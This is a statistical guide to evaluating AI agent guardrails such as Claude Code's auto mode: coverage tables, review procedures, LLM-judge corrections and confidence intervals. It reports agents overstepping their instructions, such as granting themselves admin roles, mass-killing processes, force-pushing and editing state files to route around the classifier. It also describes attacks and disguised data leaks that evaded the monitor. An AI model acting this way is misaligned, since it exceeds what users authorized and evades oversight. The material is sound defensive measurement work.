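Anthropic compared manual approval by users with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, from accounts that had opted in to data use for training and analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant production-level damage, such as deleting rows from a production database. Harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in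 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, and the shares of all sessions could be quite different. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the pipeline flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the auto mode ones. Serious harm would appear in 63 flagged manual sessions and 72 flagged auto mode sessions, so auto mode would be slightly worse overall. These flagging rates are invented, but the real rates could plausibly differ between the two modes. If the pipeline flags dangerous attempts as well as completed harm, each attempt that auto mode blocks adds a harmless session to its flagged total. The announcement gives neither the flagging rates nor the number of sessions.

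The two groups may also have done different work. Auto mode was still optional, and Anthropic recommends that people review actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. If users followed that advice, the manual sessions contained more opportunities for production-level harm, regardless of which mode was safer. The model that graded the sessions may also have made mistakes, and Anthropic doesn't report checking the model's grades against human judgments.

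If the grades are roughly right, the comparison shows that manual approval let serious harm through in some of these sessions, and that among flagged sessions from consenting accounts this happened more often than in auto mode. It doesn't show that switching to auto mode would cut a user's risk by more than half. The 2.4% figure also isn't a false-allowance rate, because it counts sessions rather than harmful actions.

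Anthropic also ran a controlled study that avoids most of these problems. It had 1,053 paid testers work in a test environment and replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 143 times (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands, so differences in the work can't explain the gap. But the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have approved more readily than they would at their jobs.

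### Building a coverage table

A set of workflows is representative if it includes the kinds of work that intended users do and the developer knows roughly how common each kind is. A coverage table lists them. This one is for an invented guardrail with 12,000 observed actions:

| Task | Host | Operating system | Agent's permissions | Rare but costly operation | Expected share of actions | Observed actions |
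|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug | Coding tool | macOS | Project folder | Discarding unsaved work | 60% | 9,000 |
| Fixing a bug | Coding tool | Windows | Project folder | Discarding unsaved work | 20% | 400 |
| Cleaning up old branches | Coding tool | Linux | Shared code server | Deleting a colleague's branch | 8% | 600 |
| Updating dependencies overnight | Build job | Linux | Publishing packages | Releasing a broken package | 10% | 2,000 |
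| Restarting a service | Chat gateway | Linux | Production administrator | Stopping the wrong service | 2% | 0 |

Windows users should account for 20% of actions but supplied only about 3% of the log. The developer can correct for that by giving their results more weight, though an estimate from 400 actions will be rough. Weighting can't correct for the last row because no one has observed that work, so the stability claim should exclude it until someone does.

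The permissions column should include any rules that users have written. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. In auto mode, these rules apply before the classifier unless they are so broad that they allow almost anything. Two people doing the same task can therefore send different actions to the guardrail.

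Long tasks need attention too. In Khan and K S's sample, 19 of the 45 sessions lasted more than 24 hours. Software that could replay only 2 MiB of each session's history, roughly two million characters, would have lost 48.1% of the transcript data. A collection tool with a similar limit would mostly miss what agents do late in long tasks.

The column for rare but damaging operations is the hardest to fill because an ordinary request can lead to one. Anthropic describes an agent that was supposed to set up read-only billing access but chose a role with full administrative control. Another tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods, which are groups of running programs in a cluster. Auto mode stopped both. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases that auto mode allowed. In one, the user asked the agent to deploy a project by running a particular tool, which also overwrote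 the project's source code. In the other, a requested database migration also dropped three tables. The users had asked for exactly these commands, so a developer who filled in this column from the wording of requests would have missed both operations.

Such operations could take years to turn up in live work, so developers should stage them on disposable copies. They should report the results separately, because the number of staged cases doesn't reflect how often these operations occur in practice.

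### How the mix of work changes the rate

Suppose a guardrail falsely blocks 0.2% of harmless actions in routine coding and 4% in infrastructure work, such as changing servers and databases. The overall rate is the average of the two, weighted by each kind's share of harmless actions:

- With 90% routine coding and 10% infrastructure work, it is 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 4% = 0.58%.
- With half of each, it is 0.5 × 0.2% + 0.5 × 4% = 2.1%.

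The second team would see 21 false blocks per 1,000 harmless actions instead of about 6, from the same guardrail. If the declared limit were 1%, the guardrail would exceed it for any team whose infrastructure work made up more than about 21% of its harmless actions. The second team can't discover this if the developer publishes only "0.58%", but it can calculate its own rate if the developer publishes the two rates separately.

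A change in the mix can also look like an improvement. If infrastructure work fell from 10% to 5% of the log while the developer tested a new version, the overall rate would drop from 0.58% to 0.39% even if the new version made the same decisions.

False allowances need different weights because their rate is a share of harmful actions, which may be concentrated in a kind of work that makes up little of the total. Weighting also corrects only for the mix of work. If volunteers' infrastructure work is simpler than other people's, the 4% is still too low.

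The mix of workflows will keep changing after release. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) studied classifiers that label exchanges with a language model as safe or unsafe. One of them, Beaver, agreed with the researchers' written policy on 78.7% of one dataset and 89.8% of another. The paper also points out that the block rate can stay flat while a classifier misses more and more harmful content, because missed content counts as allowed. A steady block rate after release is therefore weak evidence that the original error rates still apply.

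### One chemistry filter, several workloads

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a clear example of a rate that depends on the workload. They block dangerous information in conversations with a language model and don't check an agent's actions, but the statistics work the same way. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested a version that targets chemical weapons on several sets of material:

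| Material | Result |
|---|---|
| 5,000 random conversations from Anthropic's chat service | Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test | 1.50% wrongly flagged |
| 1,000 chemistry-related conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats | 3.4% blocked in addition to the model's own refusals |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a test at graduate level | 26.05% wrongly flagged |

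The filter's error rate was about 17 times as high on the harder exam as on the easier one. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the classifier lacked the expertise to judge complex technical material, and found that larger classifiers generally did better. The 0.38% figure fairly described the filter for most people using the chat service, but a research chemist could reasonably have called the same filter unusable.

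*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the successor system flagged 0.05% of queries when run in shadow on live traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The paper contrasts this with the earlier 0.38%, but the two figures measure different things. The earlier one is an increase in refusals across sampled conversations, each of which may contain many queries, while the later one is a share of queries to a newer model. The paper also gives a production refusal rate of 0.073% for the team's own implementation of the previous design, so the improvement over that implementation is real but modest. Two intermediate designs had lower rates than the new system, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The new system's main advantages over those two are that it uses much less compute and resists attacks better.

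The same paper shows why a developer can't assume that a threshold set on one workload will give the same refusal rate on another. The researchers adjusted both the previous design and one of the intermediate designs to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. On production traffic, the previous design refused 0.073% and the intermediate one 0.038%. The new system's 0.05% is an average over all traffic, so it doesn't show how often a chemist would be refused.

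### An independent test on ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on requests whose purpose was clear but whose limits were not. Its 128 prompts covered four kinds of task and varied in how specific the request was, how many items it might affect and how much was at stake. One prompt named the exact computing job to cancel, while another mentioned only that a stale job "could use attention". Each test environment contained both items that the user had authorized and similar ones that the agent had to leave alone. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe ones (81.0%) and blocked 22 of the 111 safe ones (19.8%).

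| Task | False allowances | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling jobs | 17 of 32 (53.1%) | 6 of 57 (10.5%) |
| Deleting stored files | 78 of 84 (92.9%) | 1 of 4 (25.0%) |
| Cleaning up branches | 17 of 22 (77.3%) | 2 of 10 (20.0%) |
| Restarting services | 3 of 4 (75.0%) | 13 of 40 (32.5%) |

(The paper's text gives 29.5% for false blocks in the last row, which appears to divide by all 44 actions instead of the 40 safe ones.)

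Much of the 81.0% comes from actions the classifier never checked. Auto mode lets an agent edit files inside the project folder without a check because people can review those edits later. In the test, those folders also held the files that recorded which jobs and stored objects existed. When an agent couldn't find the usual command, it often edited these files directly. Such edits made up 93 of the 253 actions and 51 of the unsafe actions that were allowed. Among the actions the classifier did check, it allowed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

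These rates are far higher than the 17% and 0.4% that Anthropic measured on real actions, but both sets of figures can be true. The test consisted entirely of hard cases, and more than half of the attempted actions were unsafe. In ordinary work, most actions are things like running tests, which are easy to judge. Two hypothetical examples show how the mix of actions could explain the gap. If 1% of a user's harmless actions resemble those in the test, and auto mode blocks 19.8% of them and 0.2% of the rest, it blocks just under 0.4% overall. Likewise, if a tenth of overeager actions resemble the test's, and auto mode misses 81% of those and 10% of the others, it misses about 17% overall. Ji and colleagues also describe the gap as a sign of sensitivity to the workload, not a flaw in Anthropic's measurement.

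The test was limited to one model, artificial environments and one run per prompt. Agents also retried blocked commands one item at a time, which raised the count of false blocks for service restarts. The results date from April 2026, and Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, including the state of a code repository before a command that might discard work.

Even so, an agent that mostly cancels jobs and deletes shared files should have error rates closer to the test's than to Anthropic's. Auto mode's effect on the final outcome also varied by task. Compared with running the same agent without permission checks, it raised the share of service restarts that the agent completed safely from 43.8% to 59.4%, but made no difference to branch cleanup.

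## Reviewing false blocks, false allowances and needless approval requests

Every error rate for a guardrail depends on someone's judgment of which decisions were wrong. This judgment is easy when an agent runs a project's tests, but hard when it deletes branches after a request to "clean up". Two careful reviewers can label the same log differently if they have no written criteria for harm and permission.

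### What makes a decision wrong

A reviewer needs to know whether an action would cause harm that the user had not knowingly accepted, and whether the user had authorized the action.

| The action was | Guardrail allows | Guardrail blocks | Guardrail asks a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless and authorized | Correct | False block | Needless approval request |
| Harmful or unauthorized | False allowance | Correct | Correct |

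A request for approval is correct even if the person approves something harmful, because the mistake is then the person's. A needless request is usually less disruptive than a false block, since the person can approve the action with one click. In an overnight job with nobody there to click, it is just as disruptive.

Users don't always have the authority to approve an action. Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, and organizations can add prohibitions that their users can't override. If one of those prohibitions stopped a user from sharing a harmless script, the user might call the block false, while the user's employer would call it correct. The developer should state whose rules the reviewers applied.

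### Hard cases

A guardrail can make the right decision for the wrong reason. For example, the earlier rule against any command containing "prod" might stop one that would have wiped a production database without permission. The reviewer should count this block as correct, because the rates describe what happens to users' actions. The reviewer should also note the bad reason, since the same rule also blocks harmless commands.

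When a guardrail blocks a forbidden operation by luck, the cause is often a failed check. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails on invented scenarios in which the operation stays the same and only the evidence of permission changes. For example, a refund is acceptable while an employee's authority to issue it is active, but not after a manager revokes that authority. In one run, a small language model that had to set out its findings in a structured format let through none of the 80 forbidden operations. But the model denied only 22 of them. The software blocked the other 58 by default because it couldn't read the model's output. The same setup let through just 10 of the 80 permitted operations.

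Vague requests are harder to label because reasonable people use different rules. Anthropic instructs auto mode's classifier to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, and says that "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction. In their test of auto mode, Ji and colleagues used a more mechanical rule, under which a prompt authorized changes to exactly the items that matched its ticket number, owner and environment, however loosely the user had worded it. If a user writes "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention" and the agent tries to cancel the job, a block is false under Ji and colleagues' rule but arguably correct under Anthropic's. Both rules are defensible, but false-block rates measured under different rules can't be compared.

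Reviewers should expect many cases in which an agent oversteps on a harmless but underspecified request. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested coding agents on such requests, which are routine in running software, and found that agents overstepped consistently across the models it tested.

A harmless action can also look dangerous. *Shall We Approve?* gives the example of `make clean && make`, which normally removes old build files and rebuilds a project. A file in the project determines what `make clean` deletes. In one folder it deletes only the build files, and in another the source code and its history. A guardrail that reads only the request and the command has to treat both cases alike, so it will be wrong about one of them. If it blocks the harmless one, that is a false block, even though the guardrail could not have told the two apart from the text.

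The paper measures false blocks with 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a "safe twin" that has the same request and command but runs a harmless tool. A model that read the full conversation blocked 61.8% of the twins. The same model blocked 1.0% when it was given a report of what each command did in an isolated copy.

These cases suggest that reviewers should judge harm by what the action did or would have done, and authorization by what the user had said beforehand. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the most similar name. Even if the guess was right and the action did no harm, the user hadn't authorized a guess under Anthropic's rule, so a block would be correct.

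### A review procedure

1. Write the criteria before anyone reads the log.
2. Collect every block and every approval request, plus a random sample of allowed actions.
3. Remove the guardrail's decisions and reasons, and shuffle the records.
4. Have a reviewer mark each action as harmful or harmless and as authorized or unauthorized, quoting the user's words that authorize it. If the evidence supports more than one answer, the reviewer marks it "inconclusive".
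5. Have another reviewer label a sample of the same records independently, and report how often the two agree.
6. Settle the disagreements by discussion, then restore the guardrail's decisions and count the errors.

Jing and colleagues' guideline is a good model for the criteria. It describes 14 kinds of authorization, such as spending limits and handoffs between staff, and gives one permitted and one forbidden example of each. For a coding agent, the criteria would need to specify whether "clean up" includes deleting remote copies and whether approval of one deletion covers the next.

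Reviewers who see the guardrail's reasoning tend to find it persuasive, which is why the review of Nous by the paper's first author was open to doubt. Hiding the guardrail's decision from reviewers is simple for shadow observations because the action went ahead either way. In a log from enforcing mode, the next line of the transcript may be the denial. The developer should end such a record at the proposed action and supply any evidence about the action's effects separately.

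Jing and colleagues had three annotators with security experience label 200 cases without seeing one another's labels or any model's predictions. All three agreed on 186. Discussion of the other 14 overturned the majority's label in three, so a simple vote would have left some errors in place. Agreement on a real log will probably be lower, because these annotators saw the four versions of each scenario side by side and had all the relevant evidence in a few paragraphs.

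The percentage of actions on which reviewers agree can mislead when harmful actions are rare. Suppose two reviewers label the same 200 actions, and each marks two as harmful, with no overlap. They agree on 196 actions, or 98%, but never agree that an action is harmful. A statistic called kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and in this example it is about −0.01. The three annotators' kappa was 0.91. A developer should report kappa along with the number of actions that both reviewers marked as harmful.

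Reviewers can mark a case "inconclusive" instead of guessing, but the developer can't drop those records, because they are often the vague requests on which guardrails do worst. It is better to calculate each rate twice, counting the inconclusive cases first as errors and then as correct decisions. Jing and colleagues did something similar with two cases that were unresolved under a strict reading of the policy, and found that their conclusions held without them.

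Reviewers can resolve some inconclusive cases by asking the user who gave the instruction, preferably within a day or two. A logged approval is a poor substitute for asking, because people approve nearly every prompt.

A large number of blocks is little evidence that a guardrail is useful unless someone has reviewed whether they were correct. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, included a denial, and calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". It doesn't say how many of the denials were correct. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false block (1 − 0.996^26), so sessions of that length could produce Gusto's figure without any harmful actions.

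### An example with 2,000 decisions

Suppose a guardrail has made 2,000 shadow decisions: 40 blocks and 1,960 allowances. Reviewers examine all 40 blocks and find 30 false. They also examine a random 200 of the allowed actions and find 2 that were harmful or unauthorized. That 1% rate implies about 20 such actions among all 1,960.

| Reviewers' verdict | Blocked | Allowed (estimated) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
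| Harmless and authorized | 30 | 1,940 | 1,970 |
| Harmful or unauthorized | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |

Three rates follow:

- The guardrail falsely blocks 30 of about 1,970 harmless actions, or 1.5%.
- Only 10 of its 40 blocks are right, or 25%.
- It catches 10 of about 29.6 harmful actions (before rounding), or 34%.

If the guardrail had asked a person in those 40 cases, the same figures would describe needless requests.

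A developer who reviewed only the blocks would find that three quarters of them were false and would probably make the guardrail more lenient. But the review of allowed actions shows that the guardrail already misses about two thirds of the actions it should block. It is bad at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, so changing how strict it is would reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

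The 34% estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only two harmful actions found in the sample. If reviewers had found one, the estimate would have been about 50%. Inconclusive cases can change it about as much. If reviewers had also marked three of the 200 as inconclusive, the number of missed actions could be anywhere from 20 to 49, and the share caught could be from 34% down to 17%.

Reviewers can estimate the total number of errors by scaling up the count from a sample only if the sample is random. They should also search for words such as "delete" and "force", which may well turn up more false allowances, but they can't scale up those results and should list them separately.

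### Review by a language model

A language model could label all 1,960 allowed actions in minutes, but its mistakes would distort the result, most when harmful actions are rare.

Suppose the model correctly labels 90% of harmful actions (its sensitivity) and 97% of harmless ones (its specificity). Of the 1,960 allowed actions, it correctly flags about 18 of the 20 harmful ones and wrongly flags about 58 harmless ones. Its count of false allowances is therefore 76, nearly four times the real number, which makes the guardrail appear to catch only 12% of harmful actions.

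Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend measuring sensitivity and specificity on cases that people have labelled, and then correcting the raw figure:

corrected share = (raw share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the raw share is 3.87%, and the formula correctly gives (0.0387 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 1%. If the human-labelled cases had put the model's specificity at 98% instead of 97%, the corrected share would be 2.1%, or about 42 actions. At 96%, it would be slightly below zero, which is impossible. Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty, but for an error this rare it will be wide unless people label a great many harmless cases.

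It is more practical to have the model flag actions and people judge them. In the example, people would check the 76 flagged actions, plus a random sample of the rest to estimate what the model missed. This would take about as much work as reviewing 200 random actions, but would uncover about 18 false allowances instead of 2.

It also matters whether a reviewing model tends to err toward blocking or allowing. Jing and colleagues had a small model label their 200 cases. It agreed with the experts on 179 of the 196 it completed, but 16 of its 17 disagreements were permitted operations that it would have blocked. A reviewer with that tendency would miss false blocks and report correct allowances as false ones. The model also had to quote supporting evidence, and in 49 responses at least one quotation didn't match the source exactly, which software can check automatically. A developer should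 also avoid using the same model as guardrail and reviewer, since it is likely to make the same mistakes in both roles and so fail to catch them.

Ji and colleagues used a version of Claude to judge all 253 actions in their test, and a person independently checked 50 of them. The two agreed on 44 (kappa 0.82). Reversing all six disputed labels lowered the share of unsafe actions that auto mode missed only from 81.0% to 79.6%. But if the model's other labels were disputed at the same rate, about 30 of the 253 would be in doubt, and reversing six gives little indication of the effect of reversing 30. The researchers argue that the disputes don't affect their main findings, because none involved an unauthorized target.

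A developer who relies on a model's review should publish enough for readers to judge it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls for reporting the model's sensitivity and specificity, the number of human-labelled cases used to estimate them, and whether the results are raw or corrected. It also warns against reusing one set of human-labelled cases for several systems without justification. This warning applies to comparing two guardrail versions, because a stricter version may allow a different mix of actions, and the reviewing model could be less accurate on that mix. The human labels also contain errors, so a model's measured accuracy is its agreement with the human labeller, which may differ from its agreement with the truth (*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, 2026).

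### Anthropic's evaluation of auto mode

Anthropic's evaluation from March 2026 measured auto mode's classifier on three sets of actions. The classifier works in two stages, both using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first is a fast filter that answers only yes or no and is instructed to lean towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same input and reasons before answering. Both stages apply more than twenty rules about what to block, a short list of exceptions, and guidance on what the user has authorized. One exception covers installing software packages the project already lists.

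The three sets were:

- 10,000 real tool calls, which are actions that Claude Code proposed while Anthropic's employees used it
- 52 real overeager actions, from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards
- 1,000 artificial attempts to send out sensitive data, many of them disguised

| | False blocks, real tool calls | Missed, real overeager actions | Missed, artificial data leaks |
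|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If nearly all the 10,000 calls were harmless, the fast filter would falsely block about 850 of them and the reasoning stage would release all but 40, a large improvement for users. But the reasoning stage also releases some actions that the filter rightly blocked, including 39 of the 1,000 data leaks. It can't compensate by catching harmful actions that the filter missed, because it reviews only the actions that the filter blocked.

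The 6.6% doesn't correspond to any whole number of overeager actions, since 3 of 52 is 5.8% and 4 of 52 is 7.7%. It may be an average over several runs, but Anthropic doesn't explain it.

Anthropic found that in most of the misses, the classifier had recognized the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A variant given only the agent's actions, without the user's messages, missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

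Human reviewers can make the same mistake about consent, and having them quote the words that authorize an action helps prevent it. For example, "Clean up the PR" looks much less like permission to a reviewer who has to write it next to "overwrites the shared history".

Anthropic doesn't say how it decided which of the 10,000 calls were harmless. It may have assumed they all were. If so, the 0.4% counts any correct blocks as false, and the real false-block rate is somewhat lower. Alternatively, people may have reviewed the blocked calls. If they could read the classifier's reasons, they may have accepted some false blocks as correct, which would make the real rate higher. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the 10,000 include calls that auto mode allows without running the classifier, such as reading a file. If they do, the rate among the calls the classifier checked is higher than 0.4%.

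The evaluation reports no review of the roughly 9,960 calls that auto mode allowed. The only evidence about missed actions in real work is the set of 52 overeager actions, which is small and has two other weaknesses. Somebody had noticed each of these actions, and the ones nobody notices may also be harder for a classifier to catch. Anthropic also used the set during development, to tune the fast filter and to compare different inputs for the classifier. A classifier usually does better on cases its developers have tuned it on, so the share it misses among new overeager actions could well be above 17%. Anthropic deserves credit for calling the 17% "the honest number" and publishing it next to the much more flattering 0.4%.

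A reader also can't work out what share of auto mode's blocks are right, because that depends on how common overeager actions are. If 1 in 1,000 calls were overeager, then out of 10,000 calls, auto mode would stop about 8 of the 10 overeager ones and wrongly block 40 others, so about 17% of its blocks would be right. If 1 in 10,000 were overeager, about 2% would be right. Reviewing the blocks and a random sample of the allowed calls would have provided an estimate instead of these guesses.

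### Turning repeated mistakes into tests

False actions often share a cause. The 30 false blocks in the example might break down like this:

| Cause | False blocks | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A rule blocks every deletion of a folder, including build folders | 17 | Narrow the rule |
| The guardrail timed out and blocked by default | 7 | Repair the software and leave the rules alone |
| The guardrail couldn't see what a script would do | 4 | Supply evidence of the script's effects |
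| The guardrail misread the user's request | 2 | Clarify the instructions on authorization |

The breakdown is more useful to users than the total, because someone who never deletes build folders will see fewer than half of these blocks. The breakdown also keeps the developer from choosing the wrong fix, such as loosening the rules to make up for timeouts.

Fixing one cause of mistakes can create new ones that don't show in the totals. Jing and colleagues repaired the unreadable output described earlier by forcing the model to answer in a valid format. In the original run, this raised the number of permitted operations let through from 10 to 71 of 80, and still no forbidden ones got through. A model asked for a plain decision, without the structured findings, had let through 60 permitted operations. The repaired version let through 13 that this model had blocked but blocked 2 that it had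 let through, for a net gain of 11. One of the 2 was a $75 refund by an employee authorized to refund up to $100, and the 13 gains would not make up for that mistake at a company that issues such refunds every day.

Adding a second guardrail can cause more errors than it prevents. On another set of 1,215 access requests, one model wrongly approved a single request. Adding a second model that could veto the first model's approvals removed that error but also blocked 171 permitted requests that the first model had allowed.

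A developer should keep every confirmed mistake by the guardrail as a test and compare versions case by case. Each test needs the correct decision and the full input the guardrail had at the hook, including the user's messages. It also needs to be paired with a similar case where the opposite decision is correct. If the guardrail falsely blocked the deletion of a build folder, one test checks that it now allows this, and another checks that it still blocks the deletion of the source code. Without the second test, a developer could pass the first by removing the rule. Jing and colleagues recommend choosing in advance a set of permitted requests that every new version must honor, and not letting gains elsewhere make up for a failure in that set.

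If the guardrail uses a language model, each test should run several times, because a single run is weak evidence. Jing and colleagues ran the repaired setup three more times on the same cases, with some randomness in the model's answers, and it let through 6, 0 and 3 of the 80 forbidden operations.

The stored tests show whether known mistakes have returned. They can't measure the new version's error rate, because the developer has changed the guardrail to pass them. In the example, fixing the first two causes should remove 24 of the 30 false blocks, but that doesn't justify announcing a rate of 6 in 1,970, because the narrower deletion rule may behave differently on folders that never appeared in the log.

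That requires fresh cases, and Anthropic's later work with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, shows one way to use them. Apollo gave Anthropic some attacks that had got past auto mode and withheld another set. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it on the withheld set. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. A developer can divide ordinary mistakes the same way, using half of the reviewed cases to make repairs and leaving the other half unopened until the new version is finished.

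## How much observation supports a stated error rate

Once reviewers have labelled a log, the developer can calculate the guardrail's error rate. Four false blocks in 1,000 harmless actions is a rate of 0.4%, but the next 1,000 harmless actions might easily contain one false block or eight. Because a stability claim is about future actions, it needs to include a range around the observed rate.

### Confidence intervals for published counts

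If 100 teams each observed the same guardrail on a separate random sample of actions and calculated a 95% confidence interval, about 95 of the intervals would contain the guardrail's true error rate. Less formally, a 95% confidence interval is the range of error rates reasonably compatible with the number of errors observed.

Anthropic published two rates from its evaluation of auto mode on real actions, along with the sample sizes. The approximate counts and the intervals follow from those:

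| Measurement | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| False blocks | 40 of 10,000 | 0.4% | 0.29% to 0.54% |
| Missed overeager actions | 9 of 52 | 17% | 9% to 30% |

The first rate is precise enough for most purposes. The second is compatible with the guardrail missing anywhere from 1 in 11 overeager actions to nearly 1 in 3, and a user might reasonably turn on auto mode if it misses 1 in 11 but not if it misses nearly 1 in 3. Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many overeager actions, which are hard to collect because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody has to notice and label it.

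These are Wilson intervals, which work well for small samples and rare errors. The usual textbook method relies on a normal approximation and would give 7% to 28% for the second row. For a log with no errors, it gives 0% to 0%, which wrongly suggests that even three actions without an error are enough to prove a guardrail perfect. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the approximation for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of how reliably agents work through network interfaces, uses Wilson or the similar Clopper-Pearson intervals because the approximation fails near zero.

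An interval accounts for chance variation in the sample, but not for wrong labels or unrepresentative work. All 10,000 calls came from Anthropic employees, so the range of 0.29% to 0.54% applies to people who work as they do.

### What a clean log rules out

Suppose a guardrail has a true error rate *p* and makes *n* independent decisions. The chance that none of them is wrong is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean log would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

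(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. They say it applies to samples of more than 30.

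By this rule, 300 harmless actions without a false block rule out only error rates above about 1%. A guardrail that wrongly blocks 1 harmless action in 150 would still have about a 13% chance of blocking none of the 300. Someone whose agent takes 200 harmless actions a day would see more than one false block a day, on average, from that guardrail.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to safety tests of AI models and shows that a clean result is weak evidence about rarer errors. A clean run of 520 trials has a 59% chance of occurring if the true error rate is 0.1% and a 77% chance if it is 0.05%, so it barely helps to distinguish the two rates. A developer needs far more than 520 trials to support a claim that it has halved an error rate this low.

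Finding an error doesn't rule out a low limit, but it does increase the number of observations needed to support one. For a claim that at most 0.5% of harmless actions are falsely blocked, the approximate numbers are:

| False blocks found | Independent harmless actions needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 600 |
| 1 | 950 |
| 2 | 1,260 |
| 5 | 2,100 |
| 10 | 3,400 |

The measured rate has to be well below the limit. In the last row it is about 0.3%.

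The *n* in the rule is the number of actions somebody reviewed. If a log holds 1,960 allowed actions and reviewers check a random 200 without finding a harmful one, the upper bound is 3/200, or 1.5%, which could mean about 29 harmful actions in the full log. If the reviewers notice only half of the harmful actions they read, the bound doubles to 3%. When a trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical studies, similarly recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

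Each part of a claim also needs its own *n*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, points out that the rule of three applies to subgroups such as age groups. Suppose a clean log holds 1,200 harmless actions, 1,140 from a coding tool and 60 from an overnight build job. The upper bound is 0.26% for the coding tool but 5% for the build job. A developer who claimed a rate "below 0.25%" for both would have almost no evidence for the build job.

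False allowances take much longer to measure because *n* counts only harmful actions. To show that a guardrail misses at most 10% of them, a developer needs about 30 harmful actions without a miss. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, that takes about 30,000 observed actions, and reviewers would have to find the 30 harmful ones among them.

### Actions from the same session or user

These calculations assume that the observations are independent, so that one error doesn't make another more likely. Actions in one session usually break this assumption because they share a task, a project folder and one person's way of giving instructions. If a guardrail misreads the request "clean up the test data", it may falsely block every deletion that follows. Sessions by the same user are related too, because the user keeps the same habits, server names and permission rules.

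Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how much related questions increase the uncertainty in language models' test scores. One reading test had 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several questions about it wrong. Accounting for this made the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the true one, 3.05 times as large, so the 9,622 questions provided about as much information as 1,030 independent ones.

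The effect of repeat users can be larger still. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied whether people continue a conversation after a language model refuses a request. In one set of 36,410 conversations, 92.9% came from internet addresses that appeared more than once. In another set, accounting for repeat users made the standard error 6.55 times as large, equivalent to losing about 98% of the data. After this adjustment, two results were no longer statistically significant.

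A standard formula gives the approximate number of independent observations in a log:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of actions per session and *ρ* is the correlation between errors in the same session. Suppose 10,000 harmless actions came from 50 sessions of 200 actions each, with 40 false blocks. Suppose also that if one action in a session is falsely blocked, any other action in that session has a 5.4% chance of being falsely blocked instead of 0.4%. Then *ρ* is 0.05, and the log gives about as much information as 910 independent actions. The interval around 0.4% widens from 0.29%–0.54% to about 0.15%–1.1%. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions or employees supplied its 10,000 calls, so nobody outside the company can correct the published figure this way.

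Miller advises reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions. For a guardrail, that means reporting the numbers of sessions and users along with the number of actions, and calculating the interval with errors grouped by user. *evalci* (2026) describes a free library for this calculation, and says that research on language models has largely reported results without error bars.

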